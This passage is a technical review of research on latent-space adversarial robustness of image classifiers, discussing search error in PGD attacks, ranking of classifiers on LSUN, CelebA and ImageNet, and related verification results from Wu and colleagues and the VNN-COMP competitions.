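The correlations are rough because they compare only five groups. Two unrelated rankings of five items have a correlation of at least 0.9, positive or negative, about 8% of the time. The link with accuracy is consistent only for LAGA and LARA. On LSUN, the two average distances hardly follow accuracy, mainly because the noise-trained group has the lowest accuracy but ranks first or second by distance.

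The four measures are associated with accuracy partly because of how they are defined. An image that the classifier gets wrong before the attack has a distance of 0 and counts as vulnerable, so ordinary mistakes lower all four.

Buzhinsky and colleagues suggest a deeper reason, which they call speculative. For linear classifiers, the error rate under random normal noise determines how close the decision boundary is, and earlier experiments found a similar relationship for image networks when the attack changes pixels. The noise that Buzhinsky and colleagues add to latent codes leaves the codes' distribution unchanged, so average accuracy under this noise is the accuracy on reconstructed images, which closely follows ordinary accuracy. If the relationship also holds for a generator and classifier combined, which nobody had tested when the paper was written, accurate classifiers should have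 distant decision boundaries in latent space.

Equal latent distances can also correspond to very different images. PGD found adversarial images for the noise-trained classifiers that were farther from the originals in pixels than those for the other classifiers, even when the latent distances were similar. Pixel robustness thus affected the kind of change needed, but it did not clearly affect how large that change was in the latent space.

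### The warning about missed examples

Buzhinsky and colleagues list imprecise attacks as a threat to their study's validity, because such attacks make all four latent measures too high and might have led them to rank the classifiers wrongly. They cite Mądry and colleagues for evidence that PGD works well on pixels, but note that no similar experiments had confirmed this in latent spaces, so they used 12 restarts to try to compensate.

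To find the smallest perturbations, which determine LAGS and LARS, the study used a single PGD run with smaller steps on CelebA and LSUN instead of 12 restarts. Buzhinsky and colleagues first checked that such runs gave metric values that differed insignificantly from those of PGD with restarts. This supports using a single run, but the check would not reveal adversarial examples that neither version of PGD could reach.

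The paper doesn't report figures for this comparison, the number of steps in the latent searches, or how the results changed with the number of restarts. Readers therefore can't tell whether the twelfth restart still found new adversarial examples. The code and models are public, so a new experiment could record which runs succeed on each image and estimate how the probability of success per run varies across images.

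Buzhinsky and colleagues take the small perturbations on faces and scenes as a sign that the attack works. The small perturbations do show that the search often finds adversarial examples close by. They aren't enough to rank the classifiers, because the search could still miss more examples on one group of classifiers than on another.

### Which LSUN classifiers are the most robust?

At σ = 0.5, different groups come first on the two measures based on real LSUN images. The noise-trained group has the highest LARS at 0.103, followed by the augmented group at 0.099 and the plain group at 0.098. The plain group has the highest LARA at 44.4%, and the noise-trained group is third at 37.6%.

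Both results could be correct, since a classifier with a larger average distance can still be robust on fewer images. Suppose one classifier has distances of 0.03, 0.08, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 on five images, and another has 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.22. At a budget of 0.1, the first classifier is robust on three of the five images and the second on two. But the second has the larger average distance, 0.104 against 0.094.

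Ordinary mistakes also contribute to the disagreement. The plain group correctly classifies 96.6% of the reconstructed LSUN images, and the noise-trained group 89.9%. If shrinking the codes leaves these figures unchanged, then among images that the classifiers initially get right, 46% are robust for the plain group and 42% for the noise-trained group. Counting only these images reduces the gap in LARA from 6.8 points to about 4 and increases the noise-trained group's lead in average distance from 0.005 to 0.013. Much of the noise-trained group's disadvantage in LARA therefore comes from images it misclassifies without an attack.

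Sampling error matters most for LARS. The paper gives no standard errors for the distances, but if their standard deviation is about equal to their mean, 600 images give a standard error of about 0.004. The noise-trained group leads the plain group by 0.005 and the augmented group by 0.004, so the three are nearly tied. At σ = 1 the order changes, with the augmented group first at 0.088, the noise-trained group at 0.087 and the plain group at 0.086.

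With 600 images, each LARA estimate has a standard error of about 2 points. The 6.8-point gap is about 2.4 times the standard error of a difference between two independent samples, and the comparison is probably more precise if the groups were tested on the same images. The choice of images is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. Chance differences in training could also contribute, and using three networks per group only partly reduces their effect.

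Search error could still reverse the LARA ranking. If PGD found every adversarial example on the noise-trained classifiers but missed about 12% of the vulnerable images on the plain ones, the true values would be equal. Twelve independent runs would miss about 12% if each run had a 0.165 probability of succeeding on any given vulnerable image. If that probability instead varied evenly between 0 and 1 across images, twelve runs would miss 7.7%, and the plain group would keep a lead of about 2 points.

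Miss rates could differ by 12 points, since a verifier showed that PGD on pixels missed 11% of vulnerable images on one MNIST network and 43% on another. This study used different networks and searches, so its miss rates can't be taken from those figures. Training on noisy images might smooth a classifier's scores and make errors easier for PGD to find, which would favour the plain group in the ranking. The published figures neither support nor rule out this explanation.

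For LARS, an even smaller difference would reverse the order of the noise-trained and plain groups. The search would only have to overestimate the average distance by about 5% more for the noise-trained group. This search used a single run on LSUN, so the 12 restarts did not directly protect its ranking.

Combining the two searches for each image could tighten the existing results without new attacks. If the search for the smallest perturbation finds one shorter than 0.1, the image counts as vulnerable in LARA even if all 12 fixed-budget runs failed. A successful fixed-budget run also gives an upper limit on the distance used in LARS. The combined results could still overestimate robustness, but the two measurements of an image could no longer contradict each other.

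The result on generated images is clearer. On LSUN, LAGA is 24.4% for the plain group and 7.3% for the noise-trained group, a gap about eight times its standard error for independent samples. If the two groups' true LAGA were equal, PGD would have had to miss at least 19% of the vulnerable images on the plain classifiers, so search error is less of a concern here. But the result is weaker evidence about real photographs, because some of the generated scenes had visible flaws. The FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, was 67 for outdoor churches, compared with 25 for bedrooms and 13 to 16 for faces.

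### When a changed image no longer has a clear answer

When a generator redraws an image, a person may no longer agree with its label. Buzhinsky and colleagues point out that a person who does not exist has no correct gender. Their measures remain well defined because they require only that the classifier's decision move away from the intended class. However, a lower score need not mean that the classifier makes more mistakes by human judgement. They suggest asking people to label the adversarial images.

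The attack could also exploit weaknesses in the generators. On MNIST, the smallest perturbations were so large that they led to parts of the latent space on which the generators had not trained. On CelebA, roughly half of the smallest perturbations at σ = 0.5 produced visible artefacts. Image quality was better at σ = 1, when the search began from a more strongly shrunken code. An evaluator who cares only about realistic images would reject some of these successes, which would raise the measured robustness. Counting unrealistic examples therefore lowers the measured robustness, while missing adversarial examples raises it.

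PIONEER adds another uncertainty because it was trained only on codes of scaled length 1. Shrinking reduces every code's scaled length to 0.89 at σ = 0.5 and 0.71 at σ = 1. Buzhinsky and colleagues found that the generator still worked and that shrinking mainly softened prominent features of the image.

Random noise in the latent space was a much weaker attack than PGD. At σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical scaled length of 0.45, several times the budget of 0.1 for faces and scenes, yet it seldom changed a classifier's prediction. Even on one difficult image, whose reconstruction a plain network misclassified, the network classified 82.5% of the noisy versions correctly. Latent adversarial examples are therefore too rare for random sampling to replace a directed search.

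### A small test on ImageNet

Buzhinsky and colleagues also tested five pretrained ImageNet classifiers, four with ordinary training and one trained to be robust. They used BigGAN, which can generate images of all 1,000 classes from codes of 128 numbers. They had no encoder for it, so the test covered only generated images. The table gives the results at σ = 0.5, with a budget of 0.1 for LAGA.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Pixel severity | LAGS | LAGA |
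|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 50.2% | 0.00041 | 0.049 | 23.0% |
| AlexNet | 49.5% | 0.00075 | 0.061 | 27.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 64.2% | 0.00061 | 0.074 | 33.2% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 72.2% | 0.00080 | 0.070 | 30.5% |
| Robust network | 52.2% | 0.01101 | 0.077 | 29.7% |

The robust network's pixel severity is about 14 times that of the next best classifier, but its average latent distance is only 5% larger than ResNet-18's. It ranks first by LAGS and third by LAGA, much as the noise-trained group did on the real LSUN images. The same happens at σ = 1. Robust training may therefore affect the spread of latent distances more than their average, although a difference in search error could produce the same pattern.

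On these five classifiers, the latent measures correlated with accuracy at 0.47 to 0.68 and with pixel robustness at 0.16 to 0.57. With only five classifiers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so none of these figures is strong evidence. Buzhinsky and colleagues present the test mainly as a demonstration that their method works on larger classifiers.

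### An inconclusive link to pixel robustness

Buzhinsky and colleagues call their results on the three main tasks inconclusive. They found no evidence that improving pixel robustness also improves latent robustness, but could not conclude that the two were unrelated.

Buzhinsky and colleagues suggest that differences between the PGD searches may explain part of the inconclusive result. For LSUN and CelebA, pixel severity came from 15 chained runs with random starts, LAGS and LARS from a single run starting at zero, and LAGA and LARA from repeated runs in a ball of fixed size. They add that even with perfect searches, the measures need not correlate equally well with pixel severity, because some are averages and others are counts of images above a threshold.

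## Other evidence on gradient search in latent spaces

Buzhinsky and colleagues relied on PGD's record in pixel space because no one had tested how many latent adversarial examples it misses. The argument for doing so is that PGD works well on differentiable networks, so it should also work well on a generator followed by a classifier, which together form one differentiable network that takes a latent code and returns class scores.

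A generator combined with a classifier is a differentiable network, at least almost everywhere. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) treats the two as a single function. When a generative adversarial network trains, its generator learns from gradients that pass back to it through the images it makes, so gradients through generators must be useful in at least some places.

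PGD works well on some differentiable networks, but not all. In pixel-space tests on networks where a verifier found the exact answer, it missed between a few per cent and 43% of the vulnerable images, and thousands of restarts were sometimes not enough. PGD's good results come from particular classifiers, many of them trained against pixel attacks. That training does not directly control how the loss changes with a latent code.

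A generator can create local maxima that the classifier lacks. Suppose an image has a single pixel, and the classifier makes an error whenever the pixel's value exceeds 0.8. An attack that changes the pixel directly only has to raise its value, so it succeeds from any starting point if the budget is large enough. Now suppose a generator computes the pixel's value from a code z between −2 and 2. The value peaks at 0.5 when z = −1, dips to 0.2 at z = 0 and peaks again at 0.9 when z = 1. A search over z that starts below 0 climbs to the lower peak and gets stuck, so each run has a 50% chance of success.

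### How a generator can remove the gradient

To attack a code, PGD needs the slope of the loss with respect to the code. The chain rule gives it as

gradient for the code = J(z)ᵀ × gradient for the image,

where J(z) is a table showing how fast each pixel changes with each number in the code. If every entry of J(z) is zero, the attack has no direction to follow, however informative the classifier's own gradient is.

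This can happen in the generator's last layer. Wu and colleagues note that most image generators end in an S-shaped function that keeps pixel values in a fixed range. A common choice is the sigmoid, ρ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), whose output x lies between 0 and 1 and whose slope is x(1 − x). The slope is 0.25 for a mid-grey pixel and almost zero for a nearly black or white one.

Take a code with one number z and an image with one pixel, x = ρ(20z). The classifier makes an error when x is below 0.5, which means when z is below 0, and the loss is 0.5 − x. The chain rule gives

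slope of the loss = −1 × x(1 − x) × 20.

At z = 0.2, the pixel's value is 0.982 and the slope is about −0.35, so PGD correctly lowers z. At z = 1, the pixel differs from pure white by only two parts in a billion. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the pixel's value to exactly 1, so the slope becomes −1 × 0 × 20 = 0 and PGD leaves z unchanged.

A small gradient does not by itself hinder PGD, which keeps only the gradient's sign or divides the gradient by its length, but a gradient of exactly zero stops it. In this example, rounding makes the gradient exactly zero once 20z exceeds about 17, or z exceeds about 0.85. If the original code is z = 1 and the attack may change it by up to 1.2, about 44% of uniformly random starts lie below that point and lead to the error. Twelve such starts would all miss the error only about 0.1% of the time.

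With a generator ten times steeper, x = ρ(200z), the gradient vanishes above z = 0.085. Only 12% of starts succeed, and the chance that twelve runs all fail is 22%. The generator accounts for the entire difference, because the classifier and the distance to the nearest error are the same in both cases.

Real images have many pixels, and the gradient with respect to the latent code sums contributions from all of them. It is zero only if every pixel that affects the classifier's scores is saturated. That is less likely than in the example, since the edges of a handwritten stroke are usually grey. An evaluator can check for the problem with little computation by counting how many random starts have a zero gradient.

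When several classifiers share a generator, a code where J(z) is zero blocks the attack on all of them. This could make the overestimates of their robustness more similar and so help preserve their ranking. But the classifiers respond to different pixels and make errors in different places, so their robustness may still be overestimated by different amounts.

### Shorter codes and uneven distances

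The codes in Wu and colleagues' experiments have only 8 numbers, while a digit image has 784 pixels. This can make restarts more effective if the basin leading to an error is small. A basin half as wide as the allowed region in every direction covers 0.4% of the region in 8 dimensions, but about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ of it in 64 dimensions. Even at 0.4%, twelve runs would find the error less than 5% of the time. Basins in pixel space must often be much wider than this, since PGD regularly succeeds on images with hundreds of pixels.

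A search can also get stuck more easily in fewer dimensions. At a local maximum, the loss falls in every available direction, and a search with 8 dimensions has fewer directions that might lead out than one with 784. PGD failed at times even on the aircraft networks, which have only five inputs, so a small space does not guarantee success.

A more certain benefit of short codes is that they make other searches practical, such as grid search. A grid with ten values for each number has 100,000 points for a code of five numbers and 100 million for a code of eight. For a code of 64 numbers it has 10⁶⁴, so grid search is infeasible for the models that Buzhinsky and colleagues used.

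Distances also change their meaning. Wu and colleagues use a method by Wong and Kolter that learns a set of plausible changes from pairs of images, such as a digit and a slanted copy of it. The generator receives the original image x and a code that describes the change. The set of allowed images is

S(x) = all images G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) with ‖z‖ ≤ δ,

where μ(x) is the average code for changes to that image, σ(x) is the spread of the codes, and δ is the budget. If σ(x) is 0.1 for one image and 0.4 for another, a budget of 0.5 lets the code move by 0.05 for the first image and 0.2 for the second. As Wu and colleagues point out, the same δ therefore means different things for different images and different generators.

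Even around a single image, moving a generator's code in one direction may change many pixels, while moving it in another changes hardly any. This makes it harder to choose a step size for PGD, because steps short enough not to jump over a peak in the sensitive direction may be too short to make progress in the others. In that case, longer runs could help more than additional restarts.

Classifiers can still be compared fairly when distances are uneven, because two classifiers given the same images, generator and δ are tested on exactly the same set of changes. Comparing distances measured with different generators is much less meaningful.

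A large change can move a code outside the region on which the generator trained. Wu and colleagues report a theorem by Wong and Kolter that gives some reassurance about short codes. If the generator's training loss is low enough, then with high probability some short code approximately reproduces a real change to an image. The theorem implies that short codes cover realistic changes, but not that every short code produces a realistic image. Wu and colleagues add that the theorem's assumptions may fail in practice, and recommend that people inspect the images.

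Some evaluators avoid the problem by keeping codes within narrow limits. Wu and colleagues' largest budget, 0.5, lets each number in the code change by at most half of its usual spread. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a controller that steers an aircraft on a taxiway using generated camera images. The test keeps two latent numbers, which represent changes in the surroundings, between −0.8 and 0.8. Buzhinsky and colleagues' search for the smallest perturbation had no such narrow limit, and on digits it reached codes outside the training region.

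### A latent attack that does not use PGD

A high success rate for an attack on latent codes does not necessarily mean that PGD would succeed too. In *Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning*, Upadhyay and Mukherjee (2020) trained a small network to produce adversarial noise for latent codes, so their attack does not run gradient ascent separately for each image. They encoded the training images and measured the mean and spread of the codes in each class. The noise network used these statistics to alter a test image's code, and a decoder turned the altered code into a new image.

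The training objective rewards the network for making the second most probable class at least as probable as the first, and penalises it for changing the pixels and for making the image look structurally different. The probabilities come from a substitute classifier, so the attack does not need access to the target classifier.

Upadhyay and Mukherjee tested the attack on adversarially trained classifiers and listed published results for 20-step PGD on pixels beside their own.

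| Images | Success of the latent attack | Success of PGD on pixels | Pixel budget for PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | about 50% | 10.4% | 0.3 |
| CelebA faces | about 46% | 59.9% | 0.03 |
| SVHN house numbers | about 80% | 20.5% | 0.03 |

The latent attack did better on digits and house numbers and worse on faces. The two attacks could make different changes, so these differences do not show which search is stronger. Upadhyay and Mukherjee themselves say the results are not comparable.

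The digit results also depended heavily on a parameter called α. The classifier's accuracy under attack fell from about 70% to 50% as α went from 0.6 to 0. α appears to be the weight on the original code, so the most successful version of the attack may have produced images that had little in common with the originals. Some of those images could really belong to another class, in which case the classifier's new answer would be correct.

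A larger noise network did not find more errors. With α = 0, accuracy was about 60% when the attack used 29,000 trainable parameters and 50% when it used 12,000. The larger network should have been at least as capable, so its weaker result probably came from how it was trained. A latent attack that learns its noise in advance can therefore also overestimate robustness, and more random starts for PGD would not correct this.

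### Pixel attacks that pass through a generative model

Attacks on purification defences search over pixels rather than latent codes, but their gradients still have to pass through the generative model that cleans the image. These attacks therefore cannot directly measure how well PGD searches a latent space, but they do show what can go wrong when an evaluator computes gradients through a generative model.

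A diffusion purifier such as DiffPure removes noise over many steps, and the exact gradient through it is a product with one factor per step. Computing this gradient takes a lot of memory, so evaluators have a reason to approximate it, but a poor approximation can point the attack in the wrong direction.

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the purifier replaces both with the value of x₂. The loss is twice the first pixel of the cleaned image minus the second. Since both cleaned pixels equal x₂, the loss is x₂, and the correct attack raises x₂. If the evaluator pretends that the purifier returns the image unchanged, the calculated gradient is (2, −1). The attack then raises x₁, which has no effect, and lowers x₂, which reduces the loss.

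If an error requires x₂ to be in the top 5% of its allowed range, a run with the correct gradient always succeeds, given enough steps. A run with the wrong gradient succeeds only if it starts in that top 5%. Twelve restarts would give it twelve random guesses and raise its chance of success from 5% to 46%, so correcting the gradient would help far more than adding restarts.

On real defences, the same approximation was good enough to lower PixelDefend's accuracy sharply, but it is a poor one for diffusion purifiers. An evaluator therefore has to check the approximation for each generative model.

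### Proofs for a generator and classifier together

A verifier avoids these problems because it does not depend on gradients or starting points. Wu and colleagues joined a classifier to a generator and tried to prove that the classifier gave the right answer for every code within the budget δ. This was difficult because many verifiers handle only piecewise linear functions, and a digit generator has 784 S-shaped functions, one for each pixel.

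Their method first encloses each curve between straight lines. If the classification is correct everywhere inside the enclosure, it is also correct for the real network. If the verifier finds an apparent error, the method checks whether it lies on the actual curves. If not, the method tightens the enclosure to exclude that point and tries again.

For example, suppose the input u of a sigmoid lies between 0 and 4. The straight line joining the ends of the curve gives a lower limit of 0.74 at u = 2, but the sigmoid's true value there is 0.88. If the verifier returns a possible error with u = 2 and an output of 0.74, that error is not real. The method replaces the line with two shorter ones that meet at the true value, which rules out the false error and still keeps the whole curve inside the enclosure.

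Wu and colleagues applied the method to the first 100 correctly classified test images for each kind of change, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. The table shows how many images they proved safe.

| Kind of change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | |
| Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
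| Shear (slanting) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These counts are lower limits on robustness. For shear at δ = 0.2, at least 4 images are safe, and in principle all 100 could be, because Wu and colleagues do not say how many of the other 96 have an adversarial example and how many timed out. They suggest using such results to find which changes a network is most vulnerable to, but a low count may also mean that the proofs were hard. Attacking the 96 images would help to distinguish these explanations.

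The largest budget for which the verifier can complete a proof is likewise a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial code. Wu and colleagues measured it for shear by raising δ in steps of 0.02. On one pair of networks, the average was 0.157 with their full method and 0.104 with a faster method that did not refine the enclosures. A weak verifier thus underestimates a classifier's robustness, the opposite of a weak attack's error. Running both on the same images would give a lower and an upper limit on the true distance.

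The generator affected these distances more than the classifier did. Each figure below is an average over 100 images.

| Digit classifier | Generator with 200 hidden units | Generator with 400 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 32 and 32 hidden units | 0.157 | 0.118 |
| 64 and 32 hidden units | 0.150 | 0.121 |
| 128 and 64 hidden units | 0.146 | 0.122 |

Changing the generator lowered every average by at least 0.024, whereas the three classifiers differed by at most 0.011 with the same generator. The ranking of the classifiers also reversed, but this is weak evidence because each average has a standard error of about 0.005 and larger networks are harder to verify. Still, it would be risky to assume that a ranking found with one generator holds for another.

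### Training methods and latent proofs

Wu and colleagues also compared four ways of training a digit classifier. Ordinary training minimises the average error. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that predict the label under several different conditions. PGD training uses adversarial pixel changes, and model-based training uses changes made by the generator. The last two columns show the share of 500 correctly classified images that the verifier proved safe against shear.

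| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on generated changes | Proved safe, δ = 0.05 | Proved safe, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| PGD on pixels | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| Model-based | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

Compared with ordinary training, pixel training raised the proved share by 11.4 points at δ = 0.1. This is weak evidence that pixel robustness can carry over to learned changes, at least for shear on this small network. The comparison isn't conclusive, because PGD training may have made the network easier to verify as well as more robust.

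Model-based training did best at both budgets. Its settings include ten steps of projected gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 and a budget of 1.0, which suggests that it used a gradient search over codes to choose its training images. If so, the search found changes that were useful for training, which is mild evidence for gradient search in latent spaces. The result does not show how many adversarial codes the search missed.

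The share of images proved safe can't settle a ranking alone. The classifier trained with invariant risk minimisation came second at δ = 0.05 and last at δ = 0.1. Wu and colleagues conclude that it is significantly less robust than the one trained with PGD, even though the two have similar accuracy on generated changes. They may be right, but the shares proved safe, 37.0% for invariant risk minimisation and 73.8% for PGD, are only lower limits, so the images that the verifier did not prove safe could reverse the order.

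### Results from the verification competitions

The team behind Marabou, the verifier that Wu and colleagues used, turned the shear problem into a task for the annual verification competition. Each case fixes an image of a digit, and the verifier must determine whether a classifier is correct for every code in a ball around the average change. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 72 cases, and the organisers used the task again in 2024.

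The 2023 competition had a second task with a generator, which makes a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier has to determine whether the estimate always stays close to the requested distance. The input has only five numbers, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. The output is a numerical estimate rather than a class, but the search is again for a harmful code, here one that puts the estimate too far from the requested distance.

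The table gives the results for both tasks, though nnenum did not enter the shear task. "Unresolved" means that a tool returned no valid answer.

| Tool | Shear: proved | Refuted | Unresolved | Vehicle: proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 67 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 13 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 66 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 66 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Marabou | 55 | 5 | 12 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
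| NNV | 0 | 4 | 68 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| nnenum | – | – | – | 6 | 11 | 4 |

α,β-CROWN resolved every case in both tasks, so exact answers are possible for small networks with short codes. In 2024, as Brix and colleagues report, both α,β-CROWN and PyRAT resolved all 21 vehicle cases, again with 8 proved and 13 refuted.

The refuted cases matter most for judging how well PGD searches. Neither the competition results nor Wu and colleagues' results separate errors found by a quick attack from errors found by exhaustive search, so the tools' totals may mix the two. Ladner and colleagues' results for SuperSimple come closer to separating them, but they cover other tasks.

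In 2023, NNV refuted four of the shear cases in about one second each. It begins by testing a fixed number of sampled inputs, so these four cases probably have adversarial regions large enough for sampling to find. The remaining case took NeuralSAT about 0.4 seconds, Marabou 2 seconds and PyRAT 142 seconds. NeuralSAT's speed suggests that a quick search can find this error too, but the running times are only indirect evidence, because they don't show what kind of search each tool used.

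Sampling was much less effective in Buzhinsky and colleagues' study, where random noise seldom changed a prediction but PGD often did. The shear cases may therefore be a poor guide to searches where adversarial codes are rarer and each code has 64 to 511 numbers.

Five vulnerable cases are also too few to measure a miss rate well. Even if PGD found all five, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Finding all 13 errors in the vehicle task would lower that limit to 21%. Both calculations assume that the cases are a random sample of similar problems, but the designers of a competition task may not have chosen them that way. A larger δ in the shear task would probably create more vulnerable cases, but it could also leave more cases that no verifier can resolve.
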